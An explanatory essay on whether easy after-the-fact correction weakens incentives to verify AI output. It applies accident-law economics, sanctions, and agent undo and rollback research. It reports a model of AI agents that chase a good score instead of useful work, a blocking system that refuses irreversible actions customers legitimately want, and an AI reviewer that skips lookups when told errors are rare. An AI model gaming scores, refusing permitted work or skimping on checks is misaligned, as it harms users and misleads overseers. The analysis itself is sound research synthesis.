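# Whether easy after-the-fact correction weakens incentives to verify AI output beforehand

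## The economics of checking first and correcting later

People who use AI systems to write, code or carry out tasks can deal with mistakes through verification or correction. Verification means checking the output before anyone acts on it or the user releases it. Correction means repairing, withdrawing or reversing the output after someone finds an error. A lawyer can look up every case an AI system cites before filing a brief, or file the brief and replace it if the other side discovers that a case does not exist. A programmer can test AI-written code before shipping it, or ship it and patch it later.

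Mistakes are now easy to correct in many settings. Software companies repair their products over the internet, some AI agents have an undo function, and some laws give a firm a few weeks to fix a violation before a regulator may sue. People who can easily fix a mistake have less reason to look for it first. Skipping the check is often sensible, because checking can take more time and money than it saves. But sometimes the person who skips the check saves time while a client, a judge or a stranger bears the consequences of the mistake. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss from their errors.

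The economics of accidents, insurance and law enforcement already has tools for telling a sensible saving from moral hazard, and most of them require only arithmetic.

### When a check is worth its cost

A person who thinks only about costs will check when checking costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a legal test in the 1947 Carroll Towing case, after a barge broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. According to Harvard's *Legal Theory*, Hand held the owner liable because the strong winds, busy harbour and valuable cargo made the risk greater than the burden of prevention.

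Taking more care can cost more than it saves. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives the example of an accident that causes a loss of 100 and happens 15% of the time if no one takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best. Moving from moderate to high care would cost another 3 and save only 2. By the same reasoning, the best policy for checking AI output lets some errors through.

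In Shavell's example, the level of care also depends on who pays for the accident. If the person who causes it owes nothing, they take no care, because care costs money and brings them no benefit. If they must pay for the whole loss, their own costs equal society's, so they choose moderate care without anyone telling them to.

For AI output it helps to split the benefit of a check into parts. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the share of errors that the check catches, and L the loss from an error that gets out. A check that costs c is worth making when

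c < p × d × L.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms c, the cost of checking, may matter more than p, the error rate, which public discussion of AI tends to focus on. Someone who uses AI to pull a date or a sum out of a document can confirm it much faster than they could find it, so the tool saves time even if they review everything. In work that depends on judgement, checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching one, so full review leaves little gain. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) define the cost of verification as the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for a result to show whether it was right, and divided by the checker's stock of experience. Checking is therefore cheap when bad work shows within seconds and expensive when it takes years to show, and in the second case a plan to correct later also has to wait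 years for the first sign of trouble.

### What cheap correction changes

Correction reduces L. In Shavell's example, workers accidentally drop a telephone pole through the roof of a house. If the homeowner does nothing, rain gets in and the losses reach 150. If the homeowner spends 10 on moving things out of the attic, the losses are only 100. The accident therefore costs 110, and that total should determine how much care the telephone company takes. The company would spend too much on prevention if it guarded against a loss of 150, and too little if it counted only the 100, because that would leave out the cost of the homeowner's effort.

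Checking AI output less is defensible when it is an efficient substitution, meaning that later correction is cheaper for everyone once all costs are counted. The argument depends mostly on counting all costs, which people who praise quick fixes tend not to do.

People can rely too heavily on later correction even when they have to fix the errors themselves. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks and typically ask the user to confirm only at the end. One early error can then spoil every later step and force a restart, but confirming every step is so tedious that the user might as well do the task alone. The researchers built a model that places checks where they minimise the user's expected total time. They then had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, both with these intermediate checks and with a single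 check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Moral hazard could not explain the difference, because the same person did the checking and the redoing. The single check at the end, which is common in existing agents, came too late.

Moral hazard arises when those two costs fall on different people. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain the term's original meaning in insurance. A homeowner without insurance bears both the cost of preventing a fire and the cost of having one, and so weighs them properly. An insured homeowner still bears all the cost of prevention but gets only part of the benefit, and so takes too little care. Parra and Winter distinguish this case from that of a factory that pollutes a city's river, because the homeowner has a contract with the insurer and the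 factory has none with the city's water users. They concede that the distinction is tenuous. A wider meaning that covers both cases is more useful for AI errors, because an unchecked report can hurt both the client who paid for it and a stranger who relied on it.

Releasing AI output without reading it properly can be efficient or careless, depending on who bears the consequences of the errors, how many errors are found, and how much harm remains after correction. Economists call the part of the cost that falls on other people the external cost. The detection probability is the chance that an error is discovered after release. Reversibility is how completely someone can undo an action's effects, including its effects on others.

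Who pays for harm depends on prices as well as law. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes an idealised market in which buyers can see how much care a seller takes and know as much about the risks as the seller does. They pay less for a riskier product, by exactly the loss they expect to suffer. The seller therefore bears the full cost through the price and takes the efficient amount of care, even without legal liability. A client who could watch a consultant check each AI draft could put the same price pressure on the consultant. But a finished draft rarely shows whether anyone checked it, and the idealised market also leaves out harm to third parties.

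### A worked example

Suppose an AI-written draft has a 10% chance of containing an error, and a check that takes $30 of the user's time catches 90% of errors. The check then removes an average of 0.09 errors per draft. If errors caught before release cost nothing to fix, the check is worth doing when a released error would cost more than about $333 ($30 divided by 0.09).

**(a) Nobody can fix the error.** The error costs the user $1,000. Checking costs $30 and saves 0.09 × $1,000 = $90 on average, so the user should check and will.

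**(b) Someone finds every error, and the user fixes it for $100.** Nobody else loses anything. Checking first saves 0.09 × $100 = $9 per draft, so a user who checks loses a net $21. Skipping the check and correcting errors later is therefore efficient. A fuller model, like the one in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), would add the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If that cost were also $100, checking early would save nothing.

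**(c) Half the errors are never found.** Each error that someone finds costs the user $100 to fix and costs the finder $300, perhaps in time spent tracing the problem. Each undetected error costs other people $1,000 and the user nothing.

An average error in case (c) costs the user half of $100, or $50. It costs society, including the user, half of $400 plus half of $1,000, or $700. Checking saves the user $4.50 per draft and society $63, before subtracting the $30 cost of the check. This creates moral hazard, because the user comes out $25.50 ahead by skipping the check while society ends up $33 worse off per draft.

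Case (c) feels even safer to the user than case (b), because half of the errors never come back to them and an error therefore costs them $50 on average instead of $100. A user who judges skipping checks by the complaints they receive will conclude that it works well, especially when many errors stay hidden.

Whether a check is worthwhile can also change as AI systems improve. If the error rate fell from 10% to 3%, the same $30 check would remove only 0.027 errors per draft. Even in case (a), it would save only $27, so skipping it would be right. Better systems are a good reason to check less, but only when the user counts everyone's losses.

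Catalini and colleagues include the same problem in a model of the whole economy. A firm in their model chooses the verification budget that minimises its spending on checks plus its share of the harm from unverified AI work. The budget falls to the feasible minimum as that share approaches zero, however large the total harm, and rises when liability or insurance premiums increase the share. These results are deduced from assumptions about how firms behave and do not show how large the share is for an actual firm today.

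*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm's owner who decides how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on catching AI agents that chase a good score instead of doing useful work. In this model, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification when capacity is held fixed. If firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. A common risk changes this result because verification then also makes losses less likely. Moving a little money from AI capacity into verification raises welfare even where adding verification to the same capacity would not. A firm can therefore err by running more AI than it can check, and the remedy may be to run less.

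### The sanction that restores checking

The obvious remedy for case (c) is a sanction, which is a penalty the user pays on top of the cost of fixing an error when it is found. The sanction must be large enough to account for errors that go undetected and therefore unpenalised.

Call the sanction s. Half the errors come to light, so an average error now costs the user $50 + 0.5s. The user will check once this reaches the break-even point of $333:

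$50 + 0.5s = $333, so s = about $567.

To make the user bear the full social cost, the average has to reach $700 instead:

$50 + 0.5s = $700, so s = $1,300.

In both cases the sanction equals the amount missing from the user's own costs, divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In their example an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch 25% of offenders, so the right fine is $4,000. If a $700 precaution would prevent the harm, and the law fines only people who skip it, any fine above $2,800 is enough to get them to take it, because a 25% chance of paying $2,800 is an expected cost of $700.

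A $567 sanction is enough to induce checking only when a check costs the user $30 or less. For a user with longer or harder drafts, a check might cost $50. That user would skip it under the $567 sanction, even though it would save society $63. Under a $1,300 sanction, a check saves the user the same $63 it saves society, so the user makes the right choice whatever the check costs. The higher sanction also gives the user a reason to consider how many drafts to release.

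A legislator or a judge can also penalise the failure to check instead of the error. Checking then becomes more attractive because a user who checked but missed an error pays no penalty, and the smallest sanction that works drops from $567 to $510. However, it can be difficult to establish whether the user checked. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, criticises the Hand formula for a different reason, which is that people who take every precaution worth taking can leave the remaining risk to others. In the example, a user who always checks still releases 0.01 errors per draft, which cost other people $6.50. That cost may be acceptable for useful work, but the people who bear it did not agree to it.

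These figures depend heavily on the detection probability. The table changes only that probability and keeps everything else in case (c) the same.

| Share of errors found | Average cost of an error to the user | Average cost to society | Sanction that makes the $30 check pay | Sanction that covers the full social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $400 | $233 | $300 |
| 50% | $50 | $700 | $567 | $1,300 |
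| 25% | $25 | $850 | $1,233 | $3,300 |
| 10% | $10 | $940 | $3,233 | $9,300 |

Skipping the check is still wrong even in the top row, where every error comes to light, because the finder's $300 brings the social cost to $400, above the break-even point of $333. Finding every error does not make correction an efficient substitute for checking if finding them burdens others.

The sanctions in the bottom row are hard to use. A $9,300 penalty deters a person who cannot pay it no more than a penalty equal to everything they own. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, and it weakens the incentive most where the possible harm is largest relative to the user's means. A large penalty also gives users who discover their own mistakes a reason to keep quiet, which is why some regulators reduce penalties for those who come forward. Courts that penalise lawyers for citing invented cases have to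 weigh the same risk.

Like a higher sanction, a cheaper check can close the gap. If an equally good check cost less than $4.50, the user in case (c) would make it without the threat of a sanction, and below $9 it would be worth making even in case (b). *The Checking Problem* recommends two checks that cost almost nothing: running the same input three times and looking up whether the cited passages exist. Such checks will miss subtler errors, so a real user would have to weigh the lower price against the lower catch rate.

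### Three answers

Some people answer that a user who can correct an error for $100 whenever somebody complains will stop looking for mistakes. They are describing case (c), and they want a penalty in addition to the duty to fix the error.

Others answer that correction rightly replaces checks that cost more than they save, since spending $30 to save $9 is wasteful no matter who does it. They are describing case (b), and they are right as long as errors are discovered and nobody else is left with a loss after the user's fix.

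Others argue that easy correction makes people more careful, because they admit mistakes they would hide under a harsher rule and learn from them. In the example, finding all the errors instead of half cuts the average social cost of an error from $700 to $400, but the user then pays only $100 per error and still has no personal reason to spend $30 on a check.

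## Undo functions for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can edit files, query databases, send messages or make bookings for its user. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that instead of approving each action before it runs, users should let the agent act, check the result, and undo the action if it was wrong.

They argue that checking an action's outcome, which they call "post-facto validation", is often much easier than judging the action beforehand. An approval request often shows the user a piece of code or a command, and it is hard to tell what code will do by reading it. Approval from someone who cannot follow the code offers no protection, so a user who inspects every result may catch more errors than one who clicks through every request, and spend less time on each.

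That argument assumes the user inspects the results, because an undo button helps only with errors the user notices. It also assumes that repairing the damage can wait until someone looks, which is why Patil and colleagues add two protections.

### Undo and damage limits

The first protection is undo. Suppose an agent tidies an inbox and deletes an email that the user needs. The agent's software can restore earlier versions of its own files or database, but it usually can't do the same for a mailbox on a service like Gmail, because it doesn't control the mail server. Patil and colleagues suggest that the software save a copy of each email before deleting it, so that it can put the copy back if the user objects. To limit the storage these copies take up, the software can save its state at intervals and roll back a group of actions together.

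An email, by contrast, can't be unsent after a short time, and a saved copy doesn't help. In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant to email their boss, and the assistant sends sensitive material to the wrong person. For such actions, Patil and colleagues fall back on damage confinement, which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach. One user might let the agent read email but not send it. Another might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

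The paper's software, also called GoEx, does this crudely. It looks for the name of a service in the user's request and hands over only that service's login credentials. A request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, therefore does not give access to the user's bank account, but the message can still go to the wrong colleague.

An undo function also needs a reverse for each action. Developers can supply a list of actions and their opposites, or the language model can write the reverse command itself, which is more flexible but less safe. For example, a command to delete a sent Slack message will remove other messages too if it contains the wrong number. GoEx records which reversals worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. For databases and files, it can first test a reversal in an isolated environment, although the model generates part of that test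 as well. A user who relies on this kind of undo has skipped checking one piece of AI output because another, equally fallible piece is available to reverse it.

Older technology gives firmer guarantees. A database can keep a change pending until the user accepts it, and cancel it if the user doesn't. For files, GoEx uses Git, which programmers use to keep earlier versions of their code.

Patil and colleagues concede that for some tasks, such as an audit report, checking the process might be preferable to judging the result. A finished report can look the same whether the audit was right or wrong. They also warn that errors may surface late, after the system has made further changes on top of them. Zhou and colleagues' intermediate checks reduced this problem.

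### Files, bookings and payments

A deleted email with a saved copy is close to the ideal case for correcting later, because a user who notices the mistake can restore the email with a click, without anyone else knowing. Other actions may be harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what anyone can do about them afterwards.

| Class | Examples | What it takes to undo |
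|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file, switching on a setting | The exact opposite action |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A further action that makes up for the first, such as a correction or a cancellation with a fee |
| Irreversible | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive |

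Software can make some irreversible actions reversible by preparing for them. Deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone unless the software saves another copy first. No similar preparation works for a message, because the sender's software can't make the recipient forget what they have read. Money that has reached someone else's account is also outside the software's control.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an unwanted compensable action, no algorithm can avoid the cost of making up for it. The proof is short because their definition of compensable actions includes this cost, but it is still true in practice that a better model cannot unsend an email. It can help if a booking service adds a way to cancel, or if the agent leaves its irreversible steps until last.

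When most actions are reversible, an agent can change course without losing much finished work. Zhai and colleagues tested agents whose users changed their instructions halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

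Their measure of cost adds the compensating actions to the discarded work, but doesn't account for who bears the burden. Suppose an agent emails the wrong price to 200 customers and then sends a correction, which takes the sender a few seconds. If each customer spends one minute sorting out the confusion, they lose more than three hours in total, and a customer who has already placed an order loses more. Compensation can be easy for the user who skipped the check because most of the burden falls on other people.

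Zhai and colleagues also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that are either idempotent or reversible. The ratio is a better guide to how easily an agent can change course than to how much harm it can do. An agent with 19 reversible tools and one that makes irreversible payments scores 0.95 but can still empty a bank account.

### How far rollback has come

An agent's software can correct a mistake in two ways. It can restore a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an earlier state, or it can take a compensating action, which is a new action meant to offset the first. Restoring a checkpoint removes the mistake completely, but only from what the software recorded. A compensating action can address effects on outside parties, such as an airline or a customer, but it doesn't erase the original action.

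Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a checkpoint system for agents. Each time the model makes a decision, the system records the files in the agent's workspace and the text the model is working from. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint. The system then restores changed and deleted files, removes new ones, and gives the agent a note on what it learned from the failed attempt. The method has limits, because it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. But it restores the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again, so it does not send the same request twice.

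Agents with this system completed more of the 82 engineering tasks than agents using any of three other strategies, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one of those strategies, a separate model reviewed each action for safety before it ran. With GPT-5.4, this strategy did much worse than letting the agent proceed without review.

This is good evidence that correction works under favourable conditions. The reviewing model checked for unsafe actions rather than mistaken ones, so the test did not compare correction with checking the work for mistakes. After every submission, the test environment also reported the first requirement that the agent had failed, so the agent learned of its errors without having to look for them. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a folder gets no such report when a file is missing.

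*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey covers a selection of research, so the 6% is not an estimate of how many commercial products have an undo button.

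Even 27 is probably too high, because Ding and colleagues counted three different abilities together: reverting something in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. They consider the total almost certainly an overcount for outside effects. The standard tests of agents give developers little reason to raise the number. In these tests, a payment or deletion counts as correct if it completes the task, whether or not the agent kept the information someone would need to trace and repair it later.

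### Whether undo makes people careless

The worry that undo encourages mistakes is older than AI agents. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, took their examples from Microsoft Word. In version 5.1, a user who accidentally deleted text could still undo the deletion after switching to page view, but not after switching to outline view. Dix and colleagues argued that people learn to take risks when undo works 99% of the time, and that some of them will then make a permanent error they would have avoided if they had never had undo. They accepted that such an undo function might still be better than none.

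They did not test their argument with an experiment. The closest experiments are in *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999), which started from the economic prediction that people will think more before making a move if the move is less convenient to make. In the first experiment, people solved a puzzle by sliding and jumping pieces, and only the undo command was made less convenient. In the second, people solved the eight-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a three-by-three grid to reach a target arrangement, and the computer locked for a moment after every move. In both experiments, people planned more and found shorter solutions when they used the less convenient version. A third experiment found that a lockout had the same effects in a task that resembled office administration.

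In earlier experiments, published in 1998 and reviewed in Chambers (2006), *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, O'Hara and Payne made every move more laborious to enter, not just undo. People using the laborious version solved the eight-puzzle in fewer moves, and they kept their advantage after switching to the easy version. The same happened with a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, at least in the number of moves. When people thought aloud while solving the eight-puzzle, those using the laborious version made significantly more statements about plans.

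The undo experiment bears most directly on the worry that easy correction weakens checking beforehand. When the researchers made moves harder to take back but left ordinary moves unchanged, people planned more. Presumably they plan less when undoing is easy. The experiment supports the idea that people rely on correction instead of forethought when correction is easy, but it is not evidence of moral hazard, because the players bore the consequences of their own wrong moves.

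Planning one's own moves also differs from checking a machine's work. A puzzle player has to find the next move anyway, and planning is one way to find it. An agent's user receives finished work and has to look for a flaw that may not be there, perhaps in a subject the model handles better than they do. The player can also see the whole board, while an agent's mistake may be in a file that nobody opens for a month. Zhou and colleagues studied people monitoring AI agents, but they varied when people checked, not how easily they could undo. The puzzle experiments therefore give some evidence of the direction in which easy undo pushes people, but not of how strongly it would push someone supervising an agent.

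Further experiments by Chambers hint at remedies. In the first, people had to enter three moves at a time in the eight-puzzle, which did not improve their performance and may have worsened it. A scoreboard that rewarded planning further ahead worked better. People solved puzzles more efficiently and took no longer overall. Requiring people to approve every agent action resembles the forced version, because they can comply without doing the thinking that the rule is meant to produce.

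Telling people to be careful may not be enough either. In *The role of interface style in planning during problem solving*, Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf gave 32 students a puzzle about moving coloured balls between boxes under rules they had to discover. For half the students, the software greyed out illegal moves. Telling these students to plan carefully made no difference to how efficiently they solved the puzzle, but among the other students, those told to plan wasted fewer moves. This is weak evidence about undo, because each group had only eight students and the software prevented errors instead of reversing them. Still, it fits the suspicion that a warning to check the output will have little effect on people who feel that the software protects them from mistakes.

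### The value of trying things out

Less planning does not always lead to worse results. *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants connected cities on a map using a limited budget of roads, either with or without the option to take roads back. Those who could undo planned less thoroughly at first, as feared, but they improved their routes by reversing decisions and finished with better maps. Most reversals corrected errors, and people corrected large errors more precisely than small ones.

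In *Undoing in human planning*, Kim, Bao and colleagues used a similar task, in which people joined as many dots as possible within a fixed length. Undo was again beneficial. Participants used it more often after errors than after correct moves, but the researchers concluded that it also helped participants explore, because it is easier to judge a route after following it to the end. Someone working with an agent can do the same by having it build two versions of a spreadsheet and keeping the better one. Requiring a careful check before each attempt would discourage such exploration.

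These results seem to conflict with O'Hara and Payne's, since their participants found better solutions when undoing was harder, while players here did better when they could undo freely. The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured solutions. In the eight-puzzle, every wrong move makes the solution longer, whereas on the map only the final network of roads matters, so removed roads don't count against the player.

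Agents do both kinds of work. When an agent drafts a document or edits code in a private workspace, discarded versions hurt nobody, so only the final state matters and exploring has little downside. When an agent writes to customers or books and cancels hotel rooms, every intermediate step affects someone. Unlike many users of agents, the map-makers could also see how well they were doing.

### Checking what cannot be undone

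These findings suggest checking some actions closely and relying on undo for the rest. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,900 are reversible and 100 are payments or messages. The chance that an error gets through is 1% for an action the user reviews closely and 3% for one the user only skims.

A user who reviews everything closely has 99 errors to undo and 1 permanent error. A user who trusts the undo button and skims everything has 297 errors to undo and 3 permanent ones. If undoing takes a second, the second user will hardly notice the difference, particularly when the permanent errors hurt other people. A user who closely reviews only the 100 payments and messages and skims the rest has 297 errors to undo and 1 permanent error, after 100 close reviews instead of 10,000.

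The saving depends on knowing which 100 actions to review, and Dix and colleagues' Word users got into trouble because they could not tell when undo would fail. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to automate this distinction. A person first labels each of the agent's tools by how reversible its effects are. Before the agent uses a tool that changes something, the system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and gives that sequence the score of its weakest step. A single irreversible step brings the score to zero, which avoids the problem with the reversibility ratio. The system blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

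Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest did worse. One of those two, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. A likely reason is that customers often want something irreversible, and a system that refuses to do it fails them. The scores do not measure how much harm the blocking prevented, so blocking might still be worthwhile where mistakes are serious enough. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation instead of refusing, which is closer to the selective review in the example, but they report comparative scores only for the version that refuses.

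Asking for confirmation relies on people judging an action from a description of it, which they do badly. Patil and colleagues began with this problem, and they suggest that online services address it by offering a "dry run" that shows what an action would produce without carrying it out. Some cloud computing services already do this. The user could then see the finished email and its recipient, or the account balance after a payment, before any mistake took effect.

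## What makes people check AI output or skip the check

People may skip checks for reasons other than the mild consequences they face for errors, which is the reason assumed in the argument for sanctions. Someone who believes the output is right sees no point in checking it, and someone who finds checking tedious may avoid it even when an error would have serious consequences for them. If trust and tedium are the main reasons, easy correction does little to discourage checking, and making correction harder would not help much.

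The break-even rule, c < p × d × L, covers all of these explanations. Easy correction lowers L, the loss from an error, and tedium raises c, the cost of the check. Trust lowers p, the chance of an error, because people act on the error rate they believe in. Trust also weakens penalties, because the rule multiplies p by L. Suppose the user in case (c) of the worked example believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when 10% do. The $30 check then seems worthwhile only if a released error costs the user more than $3,333, instead of $333, and the smallest sanction that induces checking rises from $567 to $6,567.

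### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, 70% of whom thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, a habit that misses plausible errors.

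Some people who skipped the check said they trusted the system, including one who had checked at first and stopped after using it for a while. Others said that an extra step defeated the purpose of a quick tool, or that they never used AI for anything important. People who did check often mentioned the consequences of an error, such as embarrassment or a mistake in work for a client. In the reasons that Kelley and colleagues report, no one mentions that a mistake would be easy to fix later. But the survey had no question about correction, and some people may call a task unimportant because they can easily redo it.

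Nobody observed whether these people checked. Checking sounds responsible, so some may have overstated how often they do it, and others who answered "yes" may have meant only that they read the text through. The survey is also old for this subject, and Kelley and colleagues expect that habits may change as mistakes become rarer or subtler.

### A worker with three options

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models the choices of a rational, unbiased worker. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. A worker who checks and finds an error redoes the task. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer cares more about success and less about the worker's effort.

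In the paper's main illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer. The employer gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it. If doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort, a worker who gives it to the AI and doesn't check the output saves those 2 points but loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 through the lower success rate, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 and gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 2.

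Checking could repair this, but the worker gains less from it than the employer does. Catching and redoing every failed task would be worth about 3 points to this worker, before subtracting the effort of checking, and about 6.6 to the employer. A worker who spots errors easily will still check, but one who is bad at spotting them will not, because they would find too few to justify the effort.

The worker's behaviour can also change suddenly. If handing over one task is worthwhile, handing over all of them is too, so a small improvement in the AI can move someone from doing everything by hand to checking nothing. For example, a worker who needs only 1 point of effort per task and is poor at finding errors will keep doing the tasks when the AI is 65% reliable, because handing them over would save 1 point and lose 1.4. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 and the worker hands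 over everything. The improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. If the worker only believes that the AI has improved, they make the same switch and the success rate falls to 65%.

An employer who can see how much a worker checks can reward checking directly. In the paper's illustration, the reward covers a fifth of the cost of checking. More workers then check, especially those of middling ability for whom checking was already nearly worthwhile, and fewer hand over work in a way that harms the employer. The reward works only if the employer can recognise real checking, and a log showing that a document was open doesn't prove that anyone read it.

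The paper also fits the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using AI. The AI by itself matched them in 36.8%. Using AI cut the time per case by about a third. In the model, most of the remaining time goes to checking, but the clinician catches only an estimated 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is fragile because the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case. If checks do take that long and catch that few errors, people have a reason other than laziness to skip them.

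### The price of too much trust

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

The longer someone has searched a draft, the less likely it is that an error remains, so each further minute of checking is worth less. A sensible checker stops when another minute of searching would save less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it before release takes 10, and an error that gets out creates 600 minutes of work. Checking should continue until the chance of a remaining error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, that takes about 12 minutes. If 1% do, it takes less than a minute, and below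 0.85% no check is worthwhile.

These times depend on a particular pattern of detection. Under any pattern, however, a minute of checking is worth more when errors are more likely, so a person who believes errors are rarer will check less or the same amount.

Easy correction has the same effect. If a released error meant losing 60 minutes instead of 600, the stopping point would rise from 0.85% to 10%, and drafts with a 10% error rate would no longer be worth checking. In this model, a worker who thinks errors are a tenth as common as they are checks exactly as much as one who knows the true rate but bears a tenth of the avoidable loss. So an employer who sees only how long people spend checking can't tell whether they trust the system too much or have too little to lose.

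Too much trust also costs more than too little. The table applies Lijo's formulas to drafts of which 10% really contain an error.

| Error rate the worker believes in | Minutes spent checking | Errors released per 1,000 drafts | Extra cost per draft, compared with knowing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ten times too low) | 0.8 | 85 | 33.5 minutes |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 8.5 | None |
| 100% (ten times too high) | 23.9 | 0.85 | 7 minutes |

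The trusting worker saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but the additional errors take about 45 minutes to deal with later. The suspicious worker wastes 11.5 minutes on extra checking but recovers some of that time by catching more errors. If other people deal with the errors that get through, the trusting worker sees only the 11.5 minutes saved.

A worker who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. If the error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in k drafts is (1 − q)^k, which drops below 5% when k reaches about 3/q. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the worker needs 352 drafts of the same kind, all thoroughly checked and found correct. Someone who stops checking after 20 correct drafts has only ruled out error rates above 14%. Unchecked drafts that drew no complaints don't count.

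Lijo tested the effect of trust on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and its instructions set a price for every lookup and every released error. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure and the instructions gave that rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then looked up nothing.

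The prices stayed the same, so the stated error rate alone caused the difference. But a model following the arithmetic in its instructions is weak evidence about people, who rarely know either the error rate or how much harm a mistake would do.

### Keeping supervisors alert

An employer could try paying workers to check AI output even when they trust it or find checking tedious. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as AI gets more accurate. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes it for managers.

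When an employer can't see whether people check AI output and can only reward correct results, the bonus for a correct result has to be large enough to make checking worth the effort. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by p × d, where p is the chance of an error and d is the chance that the check catches it. If a check costs c, the bonus must therefore be at least c ÷ (p × d). For a $30 check that catches 90% of errors, that means $333 per correct draft when 10% of drafts contain an error, and $3,333 when 1% do. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) states the general result that the required payment is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it grows without limit as errors disappear.

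If errors become rare enough, nobody needs to check and the employer saves the money. The paradox hurts employers when errors are rare but still serious. Suppose 0.1% of drafts contain an error, and each error costs the employer $100,000. The $30 check prevents an average loss of $90, so it is worth making. But to get workers to check, the employer would have to pay a bonus of $33,333 for every correct draft, and nearly all of those drafts would have been correct anyway. A penalty of $33,333 per error would give the same incentive, and the employer would seldom have to impose it, but few workers could pay it.

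According to Wharton, an employer in this position might sensibly delay adopting a better AI system, do without human review and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. A system that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others would be more attractive, because people could check the tasks it does badly instead of searching for errors in output that is almost always right.

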